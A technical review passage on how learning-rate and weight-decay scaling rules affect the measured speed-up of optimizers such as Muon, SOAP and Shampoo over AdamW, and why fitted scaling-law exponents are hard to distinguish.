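The best-known transfer rule is the Maximal Update Parameterization (μP), which Greg Yang, Edward Hu and others worked out for SGD and Adam. It mainly requires each update to change a layer's output by an amount that doesn't depend on the layer's width. If the change shrinks with width, wide layers barely learn, and if it grows, training becomes unstable. Qiu and colleagues extended the rule to Muon, SOAP and Shampoo. Their derivation takes only a few lines of algebra for each optimizer, because they only need to consider the first training step on a single example.

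The layer multiplies an input vector x, with d_in entries, by its weight matrix W and produces an output with d_out entries. The backward pass yields a vector δ, which measures how the loss responds to each entry of the output. The gradient is then G = δxᵀ. In a network with suitable initial weights, three sizes are known:

- The entries of x are about 1.
- The entries of δ are about 1/d_out.
- The dot product of x with the vector x′ from another example is about d_in, because the same weights produced both vectors and they are therefore correlated.

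The optimizer turns G into an update Q(G), and the learning rate η multiplies it. μP requires the entries of η·Q(G)·x′ to have the same typical size at every width.

On its first step, Adam divides each entry of G by its own magnitude, which leaves only the signs. Each entry of Q(G)·x′ is therefore a sum of d_in terms of size about 1. Because x and x′ are correlated, these terms don't cancel, and the sum grows as d_in. To compensate, the learning rate has to follow

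η ∝ 1/d_in (Adam).

For Muon, G has just one nonzero singular value, |δ|·|x|, and Muon replaces it with 1, so Q(G) = δxᵀ/(|δ|·|x|). The length of x is about √d_in and the length of δ is about 1/√d_out. The entries of Q(G)·x′ therefore have the size

(1/d_out)·d_in / (√d_in/√d_out) = √(d_in/d_out),

and the learning rate has to follow

η ∝ √(d_out/d_in) (Muon).

When a model becomes three times as wide, both dimensions of each hidden layer triple, and Adam's learning rate for those layers must fall to a third, while Muon's stays the same. The standard parameterization keeps one learning rate for all widths, so it is correct for Muon's hidden layers but not for Adam's. When Qiu and colleagues applied Adam's scaling rule to Muon, the learning rate was too low in every layer of the wider models.

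The first test of the rules used transformers with three layers and widths from 128 to 4,096, trained on 100 million tokens. The best learning rate was found at width 128 and transferred to the wider models. With every optimizer, the wider models reached a lower loss under μP than under the standard parameterization.

The derivation assumes that batch size and the number of training steps don't grow with width, but in compute-optimal training, larger models train on more tokens. μP still gave near-optimal results up to a width of 2,048 in this setting, but Qiu and colleagues saw the best learning rate drift slowly downward, and they cite larger experiments with Adam in which μP set the rate considerably too high. A purely empirical rule avoids the assumption. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports grid searches in which the best learning rate follows a power law in both parameters and training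 tokens. The 2025 benchmark used a fit of this type.

### Weight decay acts as a second learning rate

At each step, AdamW and Muon both apply

W ← (1 − ηλ)·W − η·u,

where u is the optimizer's update and λ is the weight decay coefficient. The fraction of the weights removed per step is ηλ, the independent weight decay. In the compute-optimal experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the best value of ηλ fell in proportion to 1/width for Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, as earlier work had found for AdamW.

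The usual practice is to keep the weight decay coefficient λ constant as models get wider. This happens to be right for AdamW under μP, because the learning rate η falls as 1/width and so ηλ does too. Muon's η doesn't fall, so ηλ stays the same, and weight decay is three times too strong in a model three times as wide. Keeping λ constant therefore hurts Muon's performance more and more as models grow.

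Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, explain why weight decay matters so much. Modern transformers normalize the signals between layers, so multiplying a whole weight matrix by a constant hardly changes what the model computes. Only the matrix's direction matters, and a step of a given length turns a short matrix through a larger angle than a long one. The updates keep lengthening the matrix while weight decay shortens it, and the two balance at a length proportional to √(η/λ). Each step has a length proportional to η, so the angle per step is proportional to

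η/√(η/λ) = √(ηλ).

The derivation drastically simplifies training by treating the gradients as pure noise, but it makes a testable prediction that two AdamW runs with the same product ηλ should learn at the same speed even if their learning rates differ. In a test, one run used η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, and the other used η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. Their loss curves nearly coincided, and the attention matrices in the second run had about twice the norm, as the formula predicts.

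### Where μP fails at realistic widths

μP describes the limit of infinite width, and some matrix-preconditioned optimizers are still far from that limit at the widths people use. Qiu and colleagues found that the best learning rate kept rising with width, even under μP, for Shampoo with Adam grafting and for AdaMuon, a variant of Muon with Adam's rescaling on top. Grafting means that Shampoo supplies the direction of the update and Adam its overall size.

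This happens because these methods fix the typical size of the update's entries, while the effect on the layer's output depends on the update's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A d × d update with entries of size 1, spread evenly over r directions, has a spectral norm of d/√r, so the norm shrinks as r grows. The μP calculation assumes that r stays small at any width. That holds early in training, but matrix preconditioning strengthens weak directions, and later in training r grows with width. The updates of wide models are then too small by a factor of √r. No constant learning rate corrects this, since a rate high enough for late training would be unstable at the start. Muon avoids the problem because it sets all the singular values, and so the spectral norm, to 1.

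SOAP departs from the theory even at the start of training. Its rotated gradient has only a few nonzero entries in the infinite-width limit, but in a real model with large batches nearly all of them are nonzero. Adam's rescaling then enlarges even the tiny entries to about 1.

Two methods restore good transfer. Blocking splits each matrix into blocks of fixed size, which the optimizer preconditions separately. A wider layer then has more blocks rather than larger ones, which limits how much r can grow. Blocks of 128 rows and columns restored good transfer for SOAP and for grafted Shampoo. Spectral normalization measures the update's spectral norm at each step and rescales the update so that its norm is exactly √(d_out/d_in). This requires two matrix-vector products per layer per step. In the later language-model experiments, which already used blocks of 512, spectral normalization brought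 no further gain and made Shampoo somewhat worse.

Using blocks of size 512 doesn't by itself make SOAP's speed-up shrink, though blocking had seemed a possible reason for SOAP's decline in the 2025 benchmark. Qiu and colleagues used the same block size at the same widths, and SOAP kept its lead.

### A steady 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters

For their main comparison, Qiu and colleagues copied the widths and depths of the 2025 benchmark. Their Llama-type models have 32 layers and 190 million, 380 million, 640 million or 1.4 billion parameters. They trained each model on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, with 20 tokens per parameter and batches of about 0.13 million tokens. They tuned every optimizer, including the AdamW baseline, thoroughly on the smallest model, then scaled the learning rates by μP and the independent weight decay in proportion to 1/width.

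When learning rate and weight decay were both scaled suitably with model size, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all had compute multipliers of around 1.4 at every size. When both settings were held constant, all three optimizers quickly lost their advantage as the models grew, and scaling only one setting wasn't enough to preserve it. Scaling both of Muon's settings as 1/width, a rule that works for AdamW, gave a multiplier below 1.1 at 1.4 billion parameters. Muon's hidden-layer learning rate doesn't depend on width under either parameterization, so its losses under the standard parameterization must come from weight decay and from the output layer, which Adam trains.

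To check the transferred settings, they halved and doubled the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models for all four optimizers. No change lowered the loss by more than 0.1%, which is about how much identical runs differ. At an exponent of 0.05, a 0.1% difference in loss corresponds to about 2% in compute, so an error this check could miss would be small compared with a multiplier of 1.4.

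The multiplier is less certain at the largest size, 1.4 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues estimate how much compute AdamW would need to match the better optimizers' loss by drawing straight lines between AdamW's results on log-log axes. At this size, the better optimizers reach a lower loss than any AdamW run, so the line has to extend past the last AdamW result. The multiplier also excludes the compute used by the optimizer itself.

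In a side experiment, they searched for the best model size at the compute budgets of the 190M, 380M and 640M models. The best ratio of tokens to parameters was 9.6 for Adam and 7.4 for Muon, so the main comparison had trained models with both optimizers for longer than is compute-optimal. An optimizer that extracts more from each token should have a lower best ratio. In the two-variable law with α = β, making every token worth ρ tokens lowers the best ratio by a factor of ρ. The observed factor is 9.6/7.4 ≈ 1.3, close to the measured multiplier.

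The published losses from this search also let us compare the optimizers, each at its own best model size. Adam reached 3.226, 2.996 and 2.850 nats at the three budgets, and Muon reached 3.157, 2.943 and 2.806. The same straight-line method gives multipliers of roughly 1.5, 1.45 and 1.4. With an uncertainty of about 3% on each, a slow decline is more likely than not. The decline is much slower than under the standard parameterization, but calling the multiplier "steady" may be slightly too strong.

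### Fixing the length of the weights

If weight decay matters mainly because it controls the length of the weight matrices, an optimizer can fix that length directly. Hyperball, which Wen and colleagues introduce in their 2026 paper, is a wrapper around another optimizer that does this. It rescales the update to a set length, takes the step, and then returns the matrix to its initial length R:

W ← R·Normalize(W − η·R·Normalize(u)).

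Here Normalize divides a matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. There is no weight decay to tune, and η directly sets the angle of each step. As the number of layers increased from 4 to 512, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay. With Hyperball, it also varied by a factor of about 1.4 across widths from 128 to 2,048.

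The paper has the same lead author as the 2025 benchmark and starts from its result. With constant weight decay, Muon again needed only about 10% fewer training tokens than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. With Hyperball, Muon's speed-up was 20 to 30%, and it grew as training went from 1 to 8 times the compute-optimal length. In the earlier benchmark, the speed-up at this model size fell over the same range. Because the growth was measured at a fixed model size, it doesn't establish that the speed-up also grows with model size.

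Some of that gain probably comes from Hyperball rather than Muon, because the AdamW baseline did not use Hyperball. On a public benchmark that fixes the model and data and counts training steps, AdamW needed 5,625 steps to reach a loss of about 3.28 and Muon needed 3,325, a ratio of 1.7. With Hyperball, Adam needed 4,875 steps and Muon still needed 3,325. The ratio fell below 1.5, and Adam's final loss was slightly lower than Muon's. Better control of the weights can therefore increase the speed-up over the old baseline while narrowing the gap between the two optimizers. In the paper's largest run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 159 billion tokens, the final loss was 0.04 nats lower than with AdamW, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

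Even Hyperball needs a transfer rule. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Muon combined with Hyperball under two rules, using training budgets of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. With their own rule, HyperP, the combination was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as ordinary Muon at the largest budget. Without HyperP, it was competitive with ordinary Muon at intermediate budgets but then fell to 0.70 times its efficiency. Changing the rule therefore more than doubled the optimizer's efficiency, a larger difference than most studies find between Muon and AdamW. However, if ordinary Muon's settings drifted away from their best values over the same range, part of the 1.58-fold advantage comes from a weakened baseline.

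### Equal exponents in mixture-of-experts models

Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors*, also hold each matrix at a fixed length, but they add a learnable scale for every row and column, with its own learning rate. They compared AdamW, Muon and their modified Muon (MuonMD) on mixture-of-experts models trained on 7.5 to 44 billion tokens. The models had 1.2 to 6.7 billion parameters, with 270 to 810 million active per token.

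Power laws fitted without a floor to the best runs of AdamW, Muon and MuonMD all had exponents close to 0.05, so the improvement was almost entirely in the constant factor. At a loss of 2.635 nats, the compute multiplier over AdamW was 1.55 for Muon (confidence interval 1.49 to 1.63) and 2.01 for MuonMD (1.94 to 2.11). On five standard benchmarks, the largest AdamW model averaged 45.2%, the largest Muon model 47.6% and the largest MuonMD model 48.7%.

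The confidence intervals come from refitting the curve to random resamples of the runs. They cover scatter in the losses but not an error in the scaling rule, which would affect all of an optimizer's larger runs in the same direction. For AdamW and Muon, the rule was Complete(d)P, an extension of μP. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify that it holds in their setup or how it should change for Muon. They lowered Muon's learning rate as 1/width, although the derivation above leaves it constant. They also raised λ in proportion to width, which keeps √(ηλ) unchanged and may undo most of the harm. Widths varied only by a factor of two, which limits the error. If the rule did weaken Muon, its true multiplier over AdamW is above 1.55 and MuonMD's lead over Muon is overstated. If the rule weakened the AdamW baseline, both figures are too high.

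### Evidence from 8 to 72 billion parameters

For *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Mikail Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the largest models in this debate: a dense model with 8 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. They matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's, as Liu and colleagues had done, and used the same learning rate for both instead of tuning each optimizer separately. They kept weight decay λ at 0.1 throughout. When Qiu and colleagues tested this matching, the best learning rate did not transfer across widths, though they note that Liu and colleagues changed batch size, depth and training length along with width, which may explain why the matching worked for them.

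The 72-billion-parameter model trained with Muon had a lower loss at twice the batch size than the one trained with AdamW, even though it used a rule that is questionable for Muon. The benchmark results were mixed, with Muon ahead on coding (63.5% to 59.0%) and AdamW ahead on mathematics (84.0% to 80.8%).

Batch size also complicates the comparison. The baseline batch was 25 million tokens, about 200 times as large as in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues. AdamW's results got worse with larger batches, while Muon and SOAP remained stable at up to 100 million tokens. Since developers increase the batch size as they scale up, part of any advantage in large runs may come from the larger batch rather than the larger model.

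SOAP's reference implementation has a flaw that worsens with scale. To save time, it updates SOAP's coordinate system only every ten steps or so, and without the current gradient. This caused temporary oscillations in a 621-million-parameter model trained with large batches. In the 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged and the result was much worse than AdamW's. Updating the coordinates at every step with the current gradient fixed the problem, and SOAP then matched Muon. A benchmark that used the reference code at both sizes would have found that SOAP's speed-up turned into a slowdown, because of the implementation rather than the method.

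### Do these results refute the shrinking speed-up?

Scaling the learning rate and weight decay badly can make a speed-up shrink, but that doesn't prove it did so in the 2025 benchmark. Wen and colleagues did not use the standard parameterization, under which Qiu and colleagues saw the gains vanish. Wen and colleagues also checked AdamW's fitted learning rate at 1.2 billion parameters, and it held up. The obvious weakness in their tuning is that they kept Muon's weight decay fixed while adjusting AdamW's. The 2026 follow-up supports weight decay as the explanation, since replacing it with Hyperball at the same model size doubled or tripled the gain over AdamW. But Hyperball also changes how the optimizer works, so this doesn't cleanly test whether better weight decay would help ordinary Muon.

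The conflict is also smaller than the difference between 1.1 and 1.4. The 1.1 comes from runs at 8 times the compute-optimal length, whereas Qiu and colleagues trained only at 20 tokens per parameter. At that shorter length, the largest models in the 2025 benchmark showed a multiplier of about 1.2. A Muon loss less than 0.02 nats lower would raise it to 1.4, and the benchmark tested only two Muon configurations at that size.

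The speed-up multiplier therefore depends on both the optimizer and its scaling rule. A developer who keeps Muon's weight decay coefficient constant may see the gain shrink as models grow, while one who scales the coefficient with width should keep most of the gain. The better scaling rules bring the multiplier close to constant across model sizes. Muon would improve the scaling exponent only if its advantage grew with model size, and none of these experiments found such growth against a carefully checked AdamW.

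The reported advantage also tends to vary with the tuning effort. In the 2025 benchmark, AdamW was tuned far more than Muon at the largest size, and the multiplier there was 1.2 at the compute-optimal length. Qiu and colleagues checked both optimizers on the larger models and found 1.4. Hägele and colleagues checked neither after scaling up and found 1.55. The models and data differ too much for tuning to be the only cause, but uneven tuning would produce this order.

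## Why fitted exponents are hard to tell apart

Most of the experiments so far compared optimizers at several model sizes and looked for a trend in the speed-up. A more direct way to compare exponents is to fit a scaling law to each optimizer's losses. Wen and colleagues and Volkova and colleagues both did this for AdamW and Muon, but reached opposite conclusions about which optimizer has the higher parameter exponent and which has the higher floor. Each law fits its own data closely, but laws with quite different exponents give almost the same losses over the range of model sizes that researchers can afford to train.

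### The exponent comes from the bend in the curve

Write u for ln C, so that the law in compute becomes L = E + A·e^(−γu). Its first two derivatives are

L′ = −γ·(L − E) and L″ = γ²·(L − E),

and dividing one by the other gives γ = −L″/L′. The exponent is the ratio of the curve's bend to its slope. A few training runs are enough to measure the height and slope of the curve, but these two numbers can't determine three unknowns. The third piece of information is the bend, which is slight and easily lost in noise. An experimenter who overestimates the bend gets an exponent that is too high and, to compensate, a floor that is too high.

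For example, suppose a scaling law has the refitted Chinchilla values, a floor of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178, and its reducible loss is 0.9 nats in the middle of a hundredfold range of compute. A second law with a floor of 1.70, an exponent of 0.157 and a suitable coefficient stays within 0.005 nats of the first throughout that range. At 100,000 times the compute of the largest run, however, the first law gives a loss of 1.90 and the second 1.82. The second law gives the lower loss, despite its lower exponent, because its floor is lower. The largest gap within the range grows roughly with the square of the range's logarithm, from about 0.001 nats for a tenfold range to nearly 0.02 for a 10,000-fold one.

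Leaving out the floor makes the fit stable but gives the wrong exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the losses of six models from Pythia, a public family of language models, and finds that dropping the floor changes the parameter exponent by nearly a factor of two. Subtracting an estimated floor and fitting a straight line to the rest works only if the estimate is extremely accurate. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the floor is the hardest parameter to identify, because only runs with both a large model and a lot of data reveal it. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that the floor and the curve's shape parameter are a single degree of freedom, so a fitted floor doesn't measure the true one.

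A law in both parameters and tokens has another ambiguity. If every run uses k tokens per parameter, then D = kN and the law becomes

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·k^(−β)·N^(−β).

When α and β are close, the last two terms are nearly the same function of N, so we can't tell from the losses how much each contributes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) analyzes this problem for several forms of the law. Training at several tokens-per-parameter ratios remedies it, and both optimizer studies used four.

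### Separate fits that contradict each other

Volkova and colleagues trained two families of models, one based on OLMo 2 (an open language model) and one on Llama, each with its own dataset. The models had about 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens per parameter. They tested five optimizers (AdamW, Muon, Scion, Shampoo and SOAP) in over 250 runs, about one for each combination of these settings. The table compares their separate fits for AdamW and Muon with those of Wen and colleagues. The last column follows from γ = αβ/(α+β).

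| Study | Optimizer | Parameters, α | Tokens, β | Floor, E | Compute, γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | AdamW | 0.156 | 0.280 | 1.73 | 0.100 |
| Wen and colleagues | Muon | 0.186 | 0.207 | 1.81 | 0.098 |
| Volkova and colleagues | AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 | 0.21 |
| Volkova and colleagues | Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 | 0.16 |

Muon has a higher parameter exponent and a higher floor than AdamW in the first study, but both are lower than AdamW's in the second. The only consistent result is that Muon's token exponent is lower. The studies use different data and test sets, so the absolute values need not match, but the ordering of the two optimizers should be more consistent if the exponents describe the optimizers themselves.

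The laws of Wen and colleagues also show how errors in the separate terms can cancel. For a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained on 24 billion tokens, the AdamW law has a floor of 1.732, a parameter term of 0.830 and a token term of 0.340. For Muon, the terms are 1.806, 0.665 and 0.415. The individual terms differ by 0.07 to 0.17 nats, but the totals differ by only 0.016, at 2.902 for AdamW and 2.886 for Muon, and both are close to the measured losses. The runs support these totals much better than the breakdown into terms, which, read literally, would mean that Muon makes better use of parameters and worse use of tokens than AdamW.

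Volkova and colleagues tested the stability of their fits by leaving out one run at a time and refitting. The coefficients varied greatly, with A at 4,966 and a spread of 4,612 for AdamW, and B at 96 and a spread of 973 for Shampoo. The predicted losses barely changed, because each coefficient shifted together with its exponent and kept A/N^α and B/D^β nearly constant. For example, at 300 million parameters, raising α by 0.03 and multiplying A by 1.8 gives the same loss.

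The reported errors on the exponents, 0.49 ± 0.03 for AdamW's α and 0.40 ± 0.01 for Muon's, are far smaller than the sampling error because they measure the spread among refits that share almost all their data. The standard correction, the jackknife, multiplies this spread by √(n − 1), where n is the number of runs. With 24 to 28 runs per optimizer, the factor is about 5. The errors become roughly 0.15 and 0.05, and the gap of 0.09 between the two optimizers is no longer significant.

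### The predicted crossing at 7 billion parameters

The prediction that AdamW will overtake Muon at 7 billion parameters comes from the same laws. Wen and colleagues fitted the five constants of each law to 16 runs. At 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the floor, parameter term and token term add up to

- AdamW: 1.7324 + 0.6311 + 0.2071 = 2.5706
- Muon: 1.8063 + 0.4787 + 0.2879 = 2.5729.

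AdamW leads by 0.0023 nats, equivalent to about 3% of the compute. On the runs used for fitting, the fits are typically off by 0.003 nats for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon. The errors are probably larger at six times the largest model's size.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted laws for Muon and AdamW cross at about 5 billion parameters. Shifting Muon's curve up or down by its own fit error of 0.005 nats puts the crossing anywhere from 3 to 10 billion. The crossing also has little to do with the exponents, since the implied compute exponents are almost equal. AdamW has the lower predicted loss at large scale because its fitted floor is 0.07 nats lower, and the floor is the least certain part of the fit. In the separate fits of Volkova and colleagues, Muon's floor is lower by 0.21 nats, which reverses the prediction. Wen and colleagues measured declining speed-ups at sizes up to 1.2 billion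 parameters, and that evidence doesn't depend on these laws.

### One set of exponents for every optimizer

Volkova and colleagues respond to the instability by removing most of the freedom from the fit. Their law is

L = A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β + E,

where A, B, α, β and E are the same for all optimizers. They estimate these five constants from the AdamW runs, hold them fixed, and then fit only ρ_N and ρ_D for each of the other optimizers. An optimizer with ρ_D = 2 gets as much from each token as AdamW gets from two, and one with ρ_N = 2 behaves as if its model were twice as large.

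If each optimizer's budget is split optimally, the compute multiplier is ρ_N·ρ_D at every scale. A constant token multiplier alone also gives a constant compute multiplier.

| Optimizer | OLMo: ρ_N | OLMo: ρ_D | OLMo: multiplier | Llama: ρ_N | Llama: ρ_D | Llama: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 | 2.0 | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.6 |
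| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.1 |
| SOAP | 0.95 | 2.57 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.7 |

Muon's two multipliers happen to match the 1.4 that Qiu and colleagues measured and the 1.9 that Liu and colleagues reported. The two families differ in architecture and data, so the comparison can't show whether architecture or data changes the multiplier.

Since ρ_N is close to 1 throughout, Volkova and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimizer mainly affects how efficiently a model uses data. This conclusion depends on the choice of variables. When they replaced token count with training time in seconds, Muon's advantage moved to the parameter term, with a factor of 1.22 for parameters and 1.01 for time. They caution that time-based factors depend heavily on hardware and implementation.

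The shared law also extrapolates better. When fitted to models below 1 billion parameters, it predicted the losses at 1.5 billion parameters with less than half the mean squared error of the separate fits.

### Does better extrapolation mean equal exponents?

The shared law can't show that optimizers have equal exponents, because it assumes they do. If Muon's token exponent were slightly higher than AdamW's, the fit would still give a single ρ_D, averaged over the range of the data. Volkova and colleagues say the factors apply only within the range of model sizes and token counts they fitted.

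The extrapolation test does not settle the question either. In the OLMo family it goes from 766 million to 1.53 billion parameters, a fourfold increase in compute at a fixed number of tokens per parameter. If one optimizer's compute exponent were 4% higher than the other's, the multiplier would grow by about 5% over that range, changing the loss by about 0.004 nats. Over five orders of magnitude of compute, the same difference in exponents would raise the multiplier by more than half.

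A law with fewer free constants often predicts better even when it is wrong, because noise affects it less. In Zhao and Ren's theory (*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, 2026), the loss of a finite model contains several power-law terms besides the floor. But when they fitted the five smallest Pythia models and predicted the three largest, a single power law with a floor did best, with an average error of 5.9%. A five-parameter version that included the extra terms fitted the small models more closely but missed the large ones by 33%. The simpler law's better predictions don't mean that the omitted terms are zero. Assuming equal exponents may likewise be a useful simplification even if the exponents differ.

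The published fit errors also suggest that the shared law is too rigid. If the optimizers shared all five constants, two factors per optimizer should be enough to fit the others about as well as AdamW. But the errors for the other four optimizers are 18 to 20 times AdamW's in the OLMo family and 3 to 5 times AdamW's in the Llama family. The exponents could still be the same, because the shared constants come from AdamW alone and its separate fit is one of the unstable ones. If the floor is too high for AdamW, it would worsen the fit for every other optimizer. A fairer test would fit all the optimizers together, once with a common token exponent and once with separate ones.

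In the theoretical part of the paper, Volkova and colleagues give a reason to expect different exponents. They analyze gradient descent on a simple bowl-shaped loss with steep and shallow directions. After k steps, the error from incomplete training falls as k^(−ω), where ω depends on the problem. Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum, changes the rate to k^(−(ω+1)). Acceleration therefore makes the curve steeper, whereas under the shared law optimizers can differ only by a constant factor.

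To reconcile the two, they assume that an unknown function converts the simple model's error into a language model's loss, and that for small errors the function behaves like the error raised to a power p. Keeping the exponent β then requires p = β/ω for plain gradient descent and p = β/(ω+1) for the accelerated version. The conversion must therefore differ between optimizers, and it absorbs the change of exponent into ρ_D. If both used the same conversion, acceleration would raise the token exponent from β to β·(ω+1)/ω, a 50% increase if ω = 2. The derivation shows that the shared law can be made consistent with the theory, but it gives no independent reason to believe that the exponents are equal.

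*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) offers an independent argument, proposing that the softmax function, which turns a model's outputs into probabilities, fixes the exponent for incomplete training at about 1/3, and that changes in architecture or data affect only the coefficients. The compute exponent would then be 1/6, or 0.167, which lies between the two estimates from the Chinchilla data. The hypothesis has not been fully verified, and applying it to optimizers would extend it beyond architecture and data. The token exponents in the separate fits, from 0.21 to 0.38, are too uncertain to confirm the hypothesis or rule it out.

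### Curvature that looks like a change of slope

So far the assumption has been that each optimizer follows an exact power law above its floor. Zhao and Ren show why this may fail at the sizes researchers can test. In their idealized model, a larger network resolves finer components of the data, and the reducible loss from limited model size is approximately

A0·N^(−α) + A1·N^(−(α+Δ1)) − A2·N^(−(α+Δ2)).

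The first term determines the exponent for very large models. The other two shrink faster but change the slope at finite size in opposite directions, so the local exponent can lie below α and then rise above it before converging to α. In the theory, replacing explicit regularization (a penalty on large weights) with gradient descent stopped early removes the negative corrections but leaves α the same. Two learning methods with the same α can therefore have different slopes in an experiment.

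Such a difference can persist over a wide range of model sizes. Suppose that α is 0.34, that the second term makes up 10% of the reducible loss, and that Δ1 is 0.125, the value Zhao and Ren used for Pythia. The local exponent is then 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.3525, almost 4% too high. In a model ten times larger it is still about 0.350. No realistic experiment would detect this curvature, so the fit would give a higher exponent. This hardly matters for a forecast over one or two orders of magnitude, but over a much longer range the apparent gain in slope turns into a constant factor.

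Zhao and Ren show that poorly scaled hyperparameters also bend the curve, which could affect the separate fits above. Volkova and colleagues retuned the learning rate for each model size but reused the other settings from the 50-million-parameter model. If those settings included Muon's weight decay, the larger Muon models probably had too much of it, which would make Muon's fitted exponents too low.

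The choice of runs can affect a fitted exponent as much as the choice of formula. Zhao and Ren used the Chinchilla runs to estimate how fast the best model size, N, grows with compute, C. For models with up to 4 billion parameters, they got N ∝ C^0.67 from all 221 runs and N ∝ C^0.56 after removing the 16 with the highest losses. Using the low-loss runs of every size, they got N ∝ C^0.48.

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) demonstrates the problem on an artificial curve whose exponent changes from about 0.47 to 0.33 at 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Several laws fit this curve almost equally well. For four real sets of training runs, the paper therefore computes the range of predictions from all laws that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure finds. A similar range for the difference between two optimizers would be more informative than a single pair of exponents.

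### What a decisive measurement would need

Suppose that one optimizer has a compute exponent of 0.178 and another 0.185, enough to raise the multiplier by a factor of about 1.5 over five orders of magnitude. Zhao and Ren describe a simple estimator that avoids fitting the floor. Train at three budgets, each larger than the last by the same factor e^h, and call the losses y1, y2 and y3. The floor cancels in the differences, so

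γ = (1/h)·ln[(y1 − y2)/(y2 − y3)].

They also derive the estimator's variance. If runs that differ only in their random seed vary by 0.003 nats on the example curve from the start of this section, and the budgets span two orders of magnitude, the standard error of the difference between two exponents is 0.0125. Reducing it to half of the 0.007 gap takes about 13 runs per budget for each optimizer. If the budgets span four orders of magnitude, two runs per budget are enough.

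If both optimizers have the same floor, then once it is fixed, two runs per optimizer, one at each end of a hundredfold range, determine each exponent to within about 0.001. The floor doesn't have to be exact, because an error in it affects both exponents in nearly the same way. In this example, an error of 0.1 nats changes their ratio by less than 1%.

Bad tuning shifts every repetition in the same direction, so more seeds don't correct for it. With a shared floor and a hundredfold range, a loss 0.019 nats too high in one optimizer's largest run would be enough to produce the entire difference in exponents, and halving the learning rate can raise the loss by that much. Both optimizers therefore need a check of learning rate and weight decay at the largest size, like the one Qiu and colleagues made. They also need runs at several ratios of tokens to parameters, so that each can use its own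 best split of the budget.

The final step is to write down the losses that equal and unequal exponents predict for a larger model not used in the fit, and then train that model. If the two predictions agree in the middle of the fitted range, they differ by about 0.012 nats at ten times the largest fitted budget, which is four times the variation between seeds. The difference is about the same at a hundred times the budget, because the multiplier grows but the loss curve flattens. A run at ten times the budget is therefore almost as good a test as one at a hundred times, provided both optimizers are equally well tuned.

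## What solvable models say about the optimizer and the exponent

Two nearby exponents are hard to tell apart from losses measured on language models, but in a simple enough model of learning the exponent can be derived mathematically. Theorists have done this for SGD, signSGD, an idealized Muon and several other optimizers, and their results conflict. In some models a better optimizer improves the exponent, while in others all well-tuned optimizers have the same exponent. Much of the conflict arises because the studies hold different things fixed as training gets longer.

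### Least squares with a power-law spectrum

Suppose a model has to learn a linear function of many inputs under the squared loss. Choose coordinates in which the inputs are uncorrelated, so that each direction i has its own variance λ_i (an eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix) and its own target coefficient w_i. Both fall off as power laws:

λ_i = i^(−a) and w_i² = i^(−b).

Directions with a large variance stand for common patterns in the data, and the long tail stands for rare ones. The weights start at zero. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error in direction i by 1 − η·λ_i, so the loss after t steps is

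L(t) = Σ i^(−(a+b))·(1 − η·λ_i)^(2t).

The learning rate can't exceed 2/λ_1, or the error in the first direction would grow. Direction i therefore takes about 1/λ_i = i^a steps to learn, and after t steps gradient descent has learned roughly the first k = t^(1/a) directions. The loss that remains is the sum over the rest, which is proportional to k^(−(a+b−1)). Substituting k gives

L(t) ∝ t^(−ω), with ω = 1 + (b − 1)/a.

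The error in any single direction decays exponentially, but the total error follows a power law because there is always another direction whose error decays more slowly.

If a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, then ω = 0.8. Gradient descent has learned about 100 directions after 1,000 steps and about 10,000 after a million. This thousandfold increase in steps reduces the loss by a factor of 1,000^0.8, or about 250.

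### How a preconditioner steepens the curve

Gradient descent is slow here because it uses one learning rate for all directions, and the first direction limits how large that rate can be. A preconditioner rescales the gradient before the step. If it multiplies the step in direction i by λ_i^(−p), the model learns that direction at the rate λ_i^(1−p), and the same derivation gives an exponent of ω/(1−p). With p = 1/2, or square-root preconditioning, the exponent doubles. In the example, the model then learns 10,000 directions in 1,000 steps, while gradient descent needs a million. With p = 1, the model learns all directions at the same rate and the loss falls exponentially.

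Whether this changes the compute exponent depends on the size of the model too. Suppose a model with N parameters can represent only the first N directions. However long it trains, a loss proportional to N^(−aω) remains, and this limit is the same for every optimizer that converges, because all of them find the same least-squares solution. The parameter exponent is therefore aω, and only the exponent in steps depends on the optimizer. With compute proportional to N·t, the formula γ = αβ/(α+β) gives

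- aω/(a+1) for gradient descent
- 2aω/(a+2) with square-root preconditioning.

In the example, these are 0.48 and 0.69. The compute multiplier then grows as the baseline's compute raised to the power a/(2(a+1)), regardless of ω. This power is greater than 1/4 for any a above 1.

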